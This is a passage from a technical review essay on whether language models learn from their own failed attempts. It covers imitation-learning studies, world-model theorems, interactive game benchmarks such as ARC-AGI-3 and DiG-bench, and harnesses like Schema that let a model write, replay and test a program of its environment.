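Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts and an expert then shows what they would have done in the same situation. This requires an expert to be available during training. They conclude that records of an expert are not enough in general, unless the learner also makes assumptions about what is hidden. Reinforcement learning should also reduce the problem, because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from the choices of a better-informed expert. This may partly explain why the later stages of training help agents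 so much, although the paper does not test language models.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The hospital's records mislead because the doctors' reasons are missing. Records of experiments don't have this problem, and many texts contain them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, ask whether someone could learn to be a scientist by reading about earlier experiments, and then carry out new ones successfully.

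Researchers built a system of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affect others and the connections change in every episode. An expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others, then uses the results to make one particular variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to copy the expert's actions from recordings, without the network ever acting during training.

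In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, either directly or through other variables. The researchers then let the network act in systems where D had the strongest influence on E, and gave it the goal of maximizing E. The network ran the experiments, detected D's effect and used it to achieve results close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched any of four simple shortcuts, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. Two of the four shortcuts relied on correlations alone.

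In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant. The network learned to experiment only on those five, even for combinations that had never appeared in the recordings, so it had learned how to choose experiments and not just a fixed list.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. Each problem contained objects of different colours, shapes and textures, and one of these three properties determined which object was correct. The model wasn't told which property it was, but it could change an object to make it stand out in one respect and then see whether choosing it earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, which only covered problems where the deciding property was one of the same two. Chinchilla could still solve problems where it was the third, but only when the examples included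 explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also picked examples that worked well on the first two properties.

Lampinen and colleagues use these results to answer the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argued that a system that only fits data can learn associations but cannot reason about actions. They point out that a system can learn passively from the results of other people's experiments, not only from observations. Scientific papers report such results, and internet text contains many descriptions of people debugging programs, including what they tried, what happened and why.

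This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' work. Lampinen's expert learns how the system works by running experiments, and the recording includes the results, so the imitator can see what the expert's later choices were based on. The hospital's doctors examined their patients, but the records omit what they found. Whether a model can safely imitate people therefore depends more on whether the text includes the basis for their choices than on how much the model has read.

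The study tested only small systems with no feedback loops and few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues also say that active learning is often more efficient, and they expect models with some active training to do better. The study shows that a learner can acquire a method of experimenting without acting, but the network still had to experiment when it met a new system, because it could not work out the connections by observation alone. This is a problem for critics who think the loop must be present during training, but it does not weaken the case for a loop during use.

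### Why a capable agent must have a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to its actions. This holds however the agent was built or trained. An agent this capable therefore can't have only habits that happen to work and no model of the world, as critics often say of language models.

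The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 80% of the time, and someone wants to find out whether an agent knows this. They could ask it to press the button ten times and choose whether to aim for the door opening at most seven times or more than seven times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. The chance of more than seven is 68%, so a good agent will choose that. If they raise the dividing line to eight, the chance of more than eight is only 38%, so a good agent will switch to "at most eight". The switching point shows that the probability is near 0.8. Anyone who can offer the agent enough of these choices can work out the probabilities for every action in every situation.

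The accuracy of the reconstruction depends on how capable the agent is. If P is the true probability of some result, n is the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall below the best possible, as a proportion, then

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and at most 0.06 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model, though the agent may still know little about very rare events.

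Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can achieve its goals perfectly, yet its choices may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. In the button example, it would only need to know which button is most likely to open the door, not how likely that is.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
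- The way the environment responds to actions never changes.
- The agent can see the whole state of the environment.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible on a large set of goals, up to a certain length.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. It covers agents that choose partly at random and environments that they can only partly see, so it fits language models better. An agent that makes random choices must still learn about its environment, although the reconstruction is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent has to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof seemed to require.

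These theorems support the defenders of language models only if the models are capable enough. If a model trained mostly on records could reliably achieve long and varied goals in some environment, it would have to contain a model of that environment, regardless of Sutton's claims about mimicry. But the theorems alone can't establish that a language model has this ability. The evidence has to come from the range of things an agent can do, because success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. The orbit network made near-perfect predictions of one kind but lacked the knowledge it needed for a different task.

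The theorems also assume that the environment never changes, and an agent that already has an accurate model of a fixed world has no reason to revise it. The theorems concern what such an agent must know, and they would apply equally to one that learned everything in advance and can learn nothing more. They do not help predict what a language model will do in an unfamiliar environment after its first attempt fails.

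## Whether models revise after their own failed attempts

Researchers can test whether a model revises after failure by putting it in a game without telling it the rules and recording what it does after a move goes wrong. Three groups have built large sets of such games. The models' weights stay fixed throughout, so a model can learn about a game only in context. Models improved quickly between the earliest and latest of these tests, so each result should be reported with its date.

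### Exploring with nothing to win

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds made of coloured cells on a grid. Some resemble arcade games, while others imitate growing plants or a sandcastle. Chance plays a part in 17 of them, so the same action in the same situation can have different results. The player can press an arrow key, click on a cell, or do nothing for a step.

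The first phase has no goal and no score. The player explores for as long as they like and can reset the world to its starting state at any time. They know what type of test will follow, but not its details, so they can prepare only by learning how the world behaves. In an ordinary game, a system can do well by finding a few moves that earn points, without learning why they work.

Each world comes with three types of test, which makes 129 problems in all:

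- **Masked-frame prediction.** The player watches a sequence with parts of the picture covered, then chooses from six options what belongs under the cover in the last frame.
- **Change detection.** The player acts in a version of the world where one rule changes partway through, and has to report the first step at which it changed. A late answer earns partial credit and an early one earns nothing.
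- **Planning.** The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, this time without the option to reset.

Change detection is the closest of these to the comparing step of the learning loop, because a player can notice that a rule has changed only by knowing what would have happened under the old rule.

The researchers recruited 517 people online and tested five reasoning models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than all five models in every world and on every type of test. Scores rose steadily with the cost of the model in 25 of the worlds, but not in the other 18.

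People and models also explored differently. People reset at least once in every world, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43. The other models reset more often, and o3 never reset in only three worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. On a scale where 1 means an identical sequence of actions, the overlap before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

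Repeating the same moves is a sensible way to run an experiment. Suppose a block vanished after a player moved right twice and clicked on it. The player can reset, move right twice and then wait. If the block still vanishes, the click did not cause it. The models seldom waited or reset, and their written reasoning suggested that they treated only clicks and key presses as informative. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association, and that only a further experiment could show whether resets helped people.

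In the masked-frame tests, the models sometimes recognized that what they were seeing contradicted a rule they had formed while exploring, but still answered according to that rule instead of revising it. This is the finding most relevant to the dispute about learning, though it comes from the models' reasoning, which may not be a complete account of how they reached their answers.

The size of the gap between people and models should also be read with caution. Because many online participants made little effort, the researchers collected 20 human attempts at each problem and used the 80th-percentile score rather than the average. If five people solved a planning problem and fifteen failed, the human score for that problem was full marks. No real person did that well on all 129 problems. Each model had only one attempt per problem. People also watched a moving picture, while the models read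 lists of colour names, 256 for a typical 16-by-16 grid. The wording of the prompt affected the models' scores too, but the gap stayed large with every wording the researchers tried.

### Scoring how quickly a player learns

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, makes tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's third test, a set of 135 games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, but no explanation of the controls or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that the player can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents.

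The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. People can solve 100% of the games in that sense, but a typical person may not be able to finish them all.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses roughly the middle one as the human baseline. The score for the level is

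level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the person needed 20 actions and the model needs 40, the model scores (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous to a system that finds the answer by chance. Only moves in the game count, so the amount of reasoning between moves does not affect the score. A model that beats the human baseline gets slightly more than full marks for the level, but these extra marks cannot make up for levels it never finished.

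Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that finished only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as the person on each, would score 25% of the 6/15 those levels are worth, or 10%.

A low score can therefore mean either that a model learns slowly or that it does not learn at all. For the models available when the test came out in March 2026, it mostly meant that they did not learn. The foundation stops a run once the model has used five times as many actions as the median person. A model that finished every level at that limit would still score about 4%, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

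### Sticking to a wrong idea

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at how two slightly later models failed, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. The foundation used coding agents to compare 160 recorded games with the correct strategies, then a person checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but never worked out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered within six steps that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture in the corner. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout and spent its moves on tests that made sense only in Breakout.

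In a third game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions after wrongly concluding that a click teleported the character it controlled. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push them. The model adjusted its theory only slightly, to the idea that clicking on each target would fill it. It never recovered, because winning the first level had seemed to confirm its mistaken rule.

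Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more theories but tended to move on without using them, even in one game where it had correctly identified a mirror effect. A Bayesian learner would avoid both mistakes because it would hold each rule only as firmly as the results justified.

### What the model is allowed to remember

Some of this failure came mostly from the test harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, the official harness was deleting its private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096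 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames.

A model in this position loses its earlier reasoning and has no notes to consult. OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model summarizes the older part of its context. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

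OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that using the same approach for every model, without any company's own settings, keeps the comparison fair. But the experiment shows that a model can fail to learn from its attempts because the software around it has discarded what it had worked out.

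ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, such as keeping private reasoning between moves and compacting long histories. Neither harness gives the model tools or advice about the games.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on the semi-private games | Harness |
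|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Official, original prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before July | 1.5% | Official, revised prompt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.16% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize hides the 55 semi-private games from the public but sends them to the companies' servers during a test. The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Both of Astra's scores were records when ARC Prize published them, and later models can barely improve on 99.9%.

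The first two rows are not strictly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that openly invited models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. It intended to keep the new prompt, so the rise from 1.5% to 62.7% should mostly reflect better models, but the difference between Astra's two scores comes almost entirely from memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses.

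Astra's score depended more on memory than on thinking time. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. In the Standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). These are single runs, so the difference could be partly luck. A model without private reasoning may also do more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

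Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even once they could win. Measured by actions, Astra needs less experience of a new game than a person does, but it needs far more computation. The run that scored 62.7% cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted.

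Giving a model better memory is different from helping it with particular games. Early on, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games. The Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its strategies suited only some games. Other methods are more general. When Astra could run code, it wrote small programs that modelled a game and checked its predictions, much as models do in the Schema harness, which the next section describes.

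### Discovery in lines of text

A model that loses a game on a large grid may have misread the grid. To avoid this, *DiG-bench* ("Discovery in Games"; Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 games made of short strings of text, most of them one line long. The player sees the current string and chooses from a few single-character actions. The rules and winning conditions are hidden and often strange. For example, in one game lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another the knaves tell the truth when the knights outnumber them.

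Each level has a step limit, but the score doesn't depend on how many steps the player uses, so that players don't lose points for experimenting. Many games also have a "creative mode", a sandbox with rules similar to the real game's and a much higher step limit.

One recorded play shows what the games require. Its third level takes the player through most of the learning loop. The player already knows that activating an object, written as *n*, builds a bridge, but the barrier on this level is three characters wide and the bridge is too short. The player switches to creative mode, experiments, and finds that standing on a "~" makes the bridge three times as long. By then the real level can no longer be won, so the player lets the remaining steps run out, restarts the level, carries the "~" to the barrier and crosses.

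Between May and August 2026, the researchers tested eight models in a basic harness that only passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and Qwen 3.6 27B, the weakest model, won one.

The researchers then gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and winning conditions, with no advice on strategy. It won 69 games. In the remaining one, it reached seven of eight levels, compared with two when it did not know the rules. It also almost stopped using creative mode. Gemini could evidently plan, keep track of the game and choose legal moves well enough to win nearly everything, but it usually could not find out for itself how a game worked.

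Knowing the rules may have improved Gemini's play partly by keeping some games short, since it seemed to play worse as its context filled up. The description also included the goal, so the experiment does not separate learning how the world works from learning what counts as winning. Nobody ran the same control on Opus 5, so its 20 losses may have other explanations.

General-purpose agent harnesses, which add tools and memory management, gave no measurable gain on the 20 hardest games. Kimi K3 did no better inside Kimi Code than in the basic harness, and Gemini did no better inside PRO-LONG. Opus 5 did not improve inside Prime Agent either, although that combination had recently scored 95.5% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Better memory management could not help much because the basic harness in DiG-bench already keeps the models' reasoning between moves where the developer allows it,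 and the games are short enough that the whole history usually fits in the context. The result is therefore consistent with the large effect of ARC Prize's Provider Adapter. Most models played each game only once, so small gains could also have gone unnoticed.

Battleday and colleagues report that humans beat every game, meaning that at least one person beat each game at the first attempt. They invited academics, students and puzzle enthusiasts, some of whom played for over an hour and took notes on paper. The researchers used these plays only to confirm that people could win, so there is no average human score to compare with Opus 5's 50. Gemini and people took about the same number of steps on the levels both completed (46 and 49 on average), but this comparison leaves out the levels Gemini failed to complete.

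The team also translated five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, finished every level of all five in about as many steps as people took. Five public games are a small sample, but the result suggests that much of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 came from trouble reading the grid or keeping track of past moves, rather than an inability to learn rules. The foundation argued that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could win a game with the Duke harness through the same interface. But that harness let the model run code to extract information from earlier frames, which could have helped it read them.

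### Revision or recall

A critic could reply that the models have seen so many games that they only have to recognize the right one. The models cannot have memorized solutions to the secret games unless something leaked. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep the semi-private games, though it admits some leakage is possible. The more serious worry is that developers could train a model on thousands of artificial games in the same style.

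The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, which used grid puzzles. It noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning matched numbers to the colours those puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. A preview of ARC-AGI-3 with three public games came out in July 2025, and all 25 public games have been available since March 2026. Every model that has done well on the test came later. ARC Prize's announcements about Opus 5 and Astra do not settle whether either model trained on these games or on imitations of them.

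A model that had trained on the public games should do unusually well on them compared with the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but the foundation's documents conflict about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, so we would expect a higher score on them even without such training. The current testing policy describes them as harder, which would make the higher score look more suspicious.

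Even a model trained on many similar games would have to find out which mechanics a new game uses. If it knows 1,000 mechanics and the game uses one of them, identifying that one takes about ten bits of information. Beyond what the opening screen reveals, the model can get these bits only from the results of its moves. It is unlikely to win by luck, because the foundation's standard was that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Gemini could not have been recalling the rules in DiG-bench, since telling it the rules raised its wins from 18 to 69.

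Battleday and colleagues suspect that newer models do well because developers now train them with RL on a vast range of environments, so many short games resemble something from training. That would make the games less novel than they look, but it wouldn't mean that the models succeed only by recall. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned a general method of experimenting from recordings, and a language model could learn something similar by practicing on many games. It is harder to tell how widely such a method works, and DiG-bench doesn't show this, because the researchers sorted the games by how hard models found them, which partly accounts for the poor results on the hardest games.

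Winning also does not prove that a model revised a mistaken idea, because a careful player could try every action before settling on a rule and then have nothing to correct. The best evidence for revision comes from games in which a rule that worked on one level fails on the next. Opus 4.7 got stuck at such a point. Astra finished nearly every level of the semi-private games, so it must usually have got past such points, either by changing its rule or by never committing to the wrong one. Secretly falsifying some results would help to distinguish these two explanations, but none of the three groups tried it. It would be easier to compare players' beliefs about the rules with the actual rules after each level, since Battleday and colleagues already ask agents in harnesses to write down at the end of a game what they have discovered.

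### What newer models have overtaken

The broad conclusion from 2025 that leading models with fixed weights learn unfamiliar games far less well than people do no longer holds for games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Astra learns most of them in fewer actions than the people ARC Prize tested. The claim that models cannot use the results of their own actions is also out of date. It was still fair for many of the games that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 played in the spring of 2026, though the harness may have made those models look worse than they were.

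AutumnBench's more specific findings may still be true of current models. Its published results cover only models from 2025, and the newer tests do not measure the same things. Astra might make better use of resets than Claude 4 Sonnet did, or it might need fewer. Astra's score does not show how it would do on change detection, or whether it would still base its answers on a rule it had just seen fail. Players in both ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench are also told when they have completed a level, so neither test shows how well a model explores when nothing it does counts as success.

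Another gap is that ARC Prize's games are, as it acknowledges, deterministic. This makes revision easier, because a single failed prediction is enough to refute a rule. In the 17 AutumnBench worlds with random events, a correct rule will sometimes seem to fail. A player who revised after every failed prediction would keep abandoning correct rules, so players have to repeat an experiment several times before deciding whether to give up a rule.

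## Language models that write and test programs of their world

A language model can predict the result of an action directly, or it can write a program that makes the prediction. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes between using the language model as the world model and using it to write the world model. The second use is close to what the program view describes. A written program makes exact predictions, so anyone can run it against past results and see where it goes wrong. It also keeps what the model has learned in a file while the weights stay fixed.

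Using a language model also makes the search in program induction easier. The model has been trained on a lot of code, so it can start from a plausible guess, and when a prediction fails, it can propose a specific repair.

### From WorldCoder to PatchWorld

In WorldCoder (2024), an early example by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, a language model writes a Python program that predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and an action. The system compares the program's predictions with its experience so far, the model revises the program where they disagree, and a planner uses the program to choose actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planning then runs only ordinary code, with no further calls to the language model.

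*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) presents a method similar to WorldCoder's, developed at the same time. Its experiments covered 18 standard RL environments, compared with WorldCoder's two grid worlds. For most of these environments, the language model received a written description and ten recorded episodes, half of them random play. A program's score is its average accuracy in predicting the recorded steps, where the next situation, the reward and whether the episode ends each count for a third. The method searches for a high-scoring program with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique better known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a program. The language model extends it, improves it after seeing a wrong prediction, or fixes a crash, and the search makes more attempts on branches that score well.

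The finished programs made predictions ten thousand to a million times faster than a language model asked for each one. But the written descriptions explained how the environments worked, so the model had much less to discover than a player of an unfamiliar game. The method also assumed that nothing in the environments was hidden or random.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, dropped the assumption about randomness. They replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, which they call experts. One might predict that pressing "left" moves the player left, and another that touching a skull kills the player. Each gives a probability to every possible outcome, and the system multiplies them:

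p(next | history) ∝ p₁(next | history)^θ₁ × p₂(next | history)^θ₂ × …

Each θ is the weight of one program. An optimizer sets the weights to fit the recorded play, and the system throws out programs whose weights are too low.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose the player presses "left" while standing against a wall. The program for "left" has weight 1 and gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to moving left, staying still and moving right. A program about walls has weight 2 and gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The system raises each probability to the power of its program's weight, multiplies the results for each outcome and rescales them to sum to 1. This gives 0.11, 0.88 and 0.01, so the system expects the player to stay still. An unexpected outcome lowers a program's weight but doesn't rule the program out, which suits worlds where a correct rule sometimes seems to fail.

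Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games, starting with less than a minute of demonstration. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its rare rewards, it collected the first key within 3,000 further steps of play. None of the other methods they tried collected it, including PPO, a standard RL algorithm, which had 20 million steps. In Pong, the system lost by an average of 12 points and WorldCoder by 17, while PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps. However, the system was not designed to explore efficiently, and it relied on an object detector that the researchers had to repair by hand for each game.

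By the end of 2025, ARC Prize was describing refinement loops as the central theme of the year's progress. These loops use feedback to improve a program step by step.

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to seven text environments, including household tasks, a web shop and the word game Wordle. Programs for these environments have to track hidden information, such as the contents of a closed drawer. PatchWorld learns the programs from logs alone, and many programs fit the same logs, including some that merely memorize them. It therefore accepts a repair only if it improves predictions on a separate set of logs. An agent that used the programs to look one step ahead averaged a 76.4% success rate across the seven environments. A variant that also stored wording from the logs predicted the text more accurately but led to worse decisions, which partly supports Sutton's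 distinction between predicting text and predicting what will happen.

### How Schema works

In most of these systems, people or fixed procedures chose much of the evidence. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to the language model. It is a harness that gives a model with frozen weights tools for four operations and a place to keep files.

First, the model writes a program P, which predicts the next observation from the current observation o, an action a and a stored state z:

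(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The hat on ô marks it as a prediction. The stored state holds whatever the screen does not show. The model determines what to treat as an object and which facts to track, whereas the designers of EMPA, the game player described earlier, supplied both.

Second, a replay tool runs the program over the history H, which contains every step of the game so far, and lists the steps where the prediction was wrong:

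M(P, Hₜ) = { i < t : ôᵢ₊₁ ≠ oᵢ₊₁ }

The comparison covers what the player sees and any signal of success or failure. The program is consistent with the history if M is empty. Since the tool normally replays the whole history, the model can immediately detect when a repair explains the latest surprise but makes an earlier prediction wrong.

Third, the model plans by searching inside the program. It names a target and a search method, and the harness tries sequences of actions in simulation, without using moves in the real game. The target can be winning the level, reaching some point on the way, or setting up a situation that would test an uncertain rule.

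Finally, the harness carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it discards the rest of the plan and returns the result to the model.

### A key that changes colour

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the player carries a key that has to match a goal. On the third level, the model's program predicted that the key would stay orange after a certain move, but it turned blue. In a replay, the program correctly predicted 138 of 139 recorded steps. The model added a rule for the object that had changed the key's colour, and the new program got all 139 right. A breadth-first search, which tries short plans before longer ones, then found a 15-move solution after visiting 795 distinct simulated situations.

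A new rule can pass the replay and still be wrong. If the player has seen only one orange key turn blue, the object might turn every key blue or move each key to the next colour in a cycle. The player can find out which only by making another move in the game.

A string puzzle from DiG-bench shows more clearly how the model chooses its tests. The player has to discover which strings of a, b, c and d a hidden rule accepts. Practice questions are free, but each wrong answer in the quiz that follows costs a life. GPT-6 Astra, playing in Schema, asked twelve practice questions on the third level:

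| Rule in the program | Strings tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | a (yes) | Suggests a rule about a |
| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba (all no) | ba contradicts the rule |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac (all yes) | ac contradicts the rule |
| More a's than b's | baa (yes), abba (no), cad (yes) | All three fit |

The last three questions, baa, abba and cad, were well chosen, because the rule "starts with a and does not end in b" fits the first nine answers but gets all three of these wrong. Astra then answered all eight quiz questions correctly. It cleared the whole game, losing one life, while its three runs at the same effort in the basic harness stopped at levels 3, 4 and 5.

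The edits to the program record each rule the model adopted and the result that led the model to revise it, which a win alone would not reveal. This is only one level, which Zeng and colleagues picked as an illustration, but it clearly shows a model with fixed weights revising a rule after a failed prediction.

### Results on three sets of games

Zeng and colleagues ran Schema on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with three models. For comparison, they ran the same models in coding harnesses (Claude Code or Codex), which let a model keep notes and run code but do not require it to model the game. Scores in the official basic harness, which provides no tools, were between 1.2% and 20.2%.

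| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Games won in Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |

In Schema, Fable 5 used fewer actions than the human baseline in every game, and 57% as many in total. In its coding harness it won only 14 games.

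Astra played each of the 21 public DiG-bench games three times with Schema and three times with the basic harness, at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

| Effort | Basic harness, main run | Schema, main run | Basic harness, mean wins | Schema, mean wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 16 | 20 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 | 18.0 | 20.3 |

The perfect score of 21 is therefore slightly better than a typical run. Schema's advantage over the basic harness was largest at medium effort and small at maximum effort, except on the hardest games. Across all runs of the three top-tier games, Astra won 17 of 27 in Schema and 5 of 27 in the basic harness.

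General-purpose harnesses had not measurably helped other models on DiG-bench's hardest games, so these results suggest that Schema adds something besides memory. But the basic harness cannot run code, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of Schema's particular design from the benefit of having any coding tools.

The third test, MazeBench, is a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms and 100 gems. Over 36 hours, Astra found 33 gems in Schema. The top 50 human players found a median of 29, and the best of them found 80. A run in Codex ended with 23 gems, and at the same point the Schema run had 30.

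The model also reused a rule it had learned much earlier in the run. After about 2,630 actions, it learned that the player slides across ice until something stops it. Nearly 25,000 actions later, it came to a new ice maze. The harness had compacted the model's context at least 35 times in between, but the rule was still in the program. The model added the new room's layout without changing the existing functions. It then found a 38-move route to a gem, and every move went as predicted.

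### Removing one part at a time

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran these tests with Opus 4.8 on the ten public ARC-AGI-3 games that took people the most actions, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
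| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No checks during action | 52.4% |

Removing the checks during action hurt performance the most. On one level, the model wrongly treated refuelling stations as reusable. After the first move of a 43-move plan, the screen showed that a used station had disappeared, but the harness played the other 42 moves anyway and the player ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's moves came after a mismatch earlier in the same plan. This is evidence that the comparing step in the learning loop matters, though some of the loss comes from committing to long plans. An agent that looked at the screen after every move could have noticed the missing station without any special tool. The squared scoring also magnifies the loss.

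The replay mainly helped by stopping new rules from breaking old ones. In a game about mirrors, the version without replay made a change that helped on the third level but reduced the number of recorded first-level steps it got right from 16 of 16 to 1. The full version's final program for that game got 267 of 268 steps right, so it failed the strict consistency condition, which the harness reports but does not enforce.

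On another level, the version without planning began with a program that had passed all 252 checks. It still needed 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for full Schema, because the model worked out its routes by hand. An accurate world model is of limited use to an agent that cannot search it for a good plan. The prose version had a similar problem in a game about fitting pieces together, taking 1,219 actions on a level that full Schema cleared in 279 by listing the possible arrangements.

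These differences are too uncertain to rank the parts. In the main Opus 4.8 run, full Schema averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points higher than in this experiment. The action limit can't explain the gap, since the main run reached its last completed level in each of these games in under 1,000 actions. Chance may well account for much of it, and removing the replay lowered the score by only 10.6 points, less than this gap. Still, all four changes lowered the score.

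### Who supplies the loop

Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge. A critic can answer that people built the replay tool, the search and the rule to stop at a mismatch, so people supplied the loop and the model only filled it in. If so, the results would support the view that a language model lacks the loop on its own. They would also fit Tenenbaum's approach, in which language models write programs that then do the reasoning.

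One way to judge this is to give the model less help. Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET built an earlier system of the same general kind, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026). In a second study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), he tested it with parts removed. All the versions ran in Codex on the 25 public games. The simplest had the model describe the game's rules in words. The next also required a program, the third added prompts to simplify it, and the last added tools for replaying the history.

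| Model and effort | Words only | Program | With simplifying | With simplifying and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
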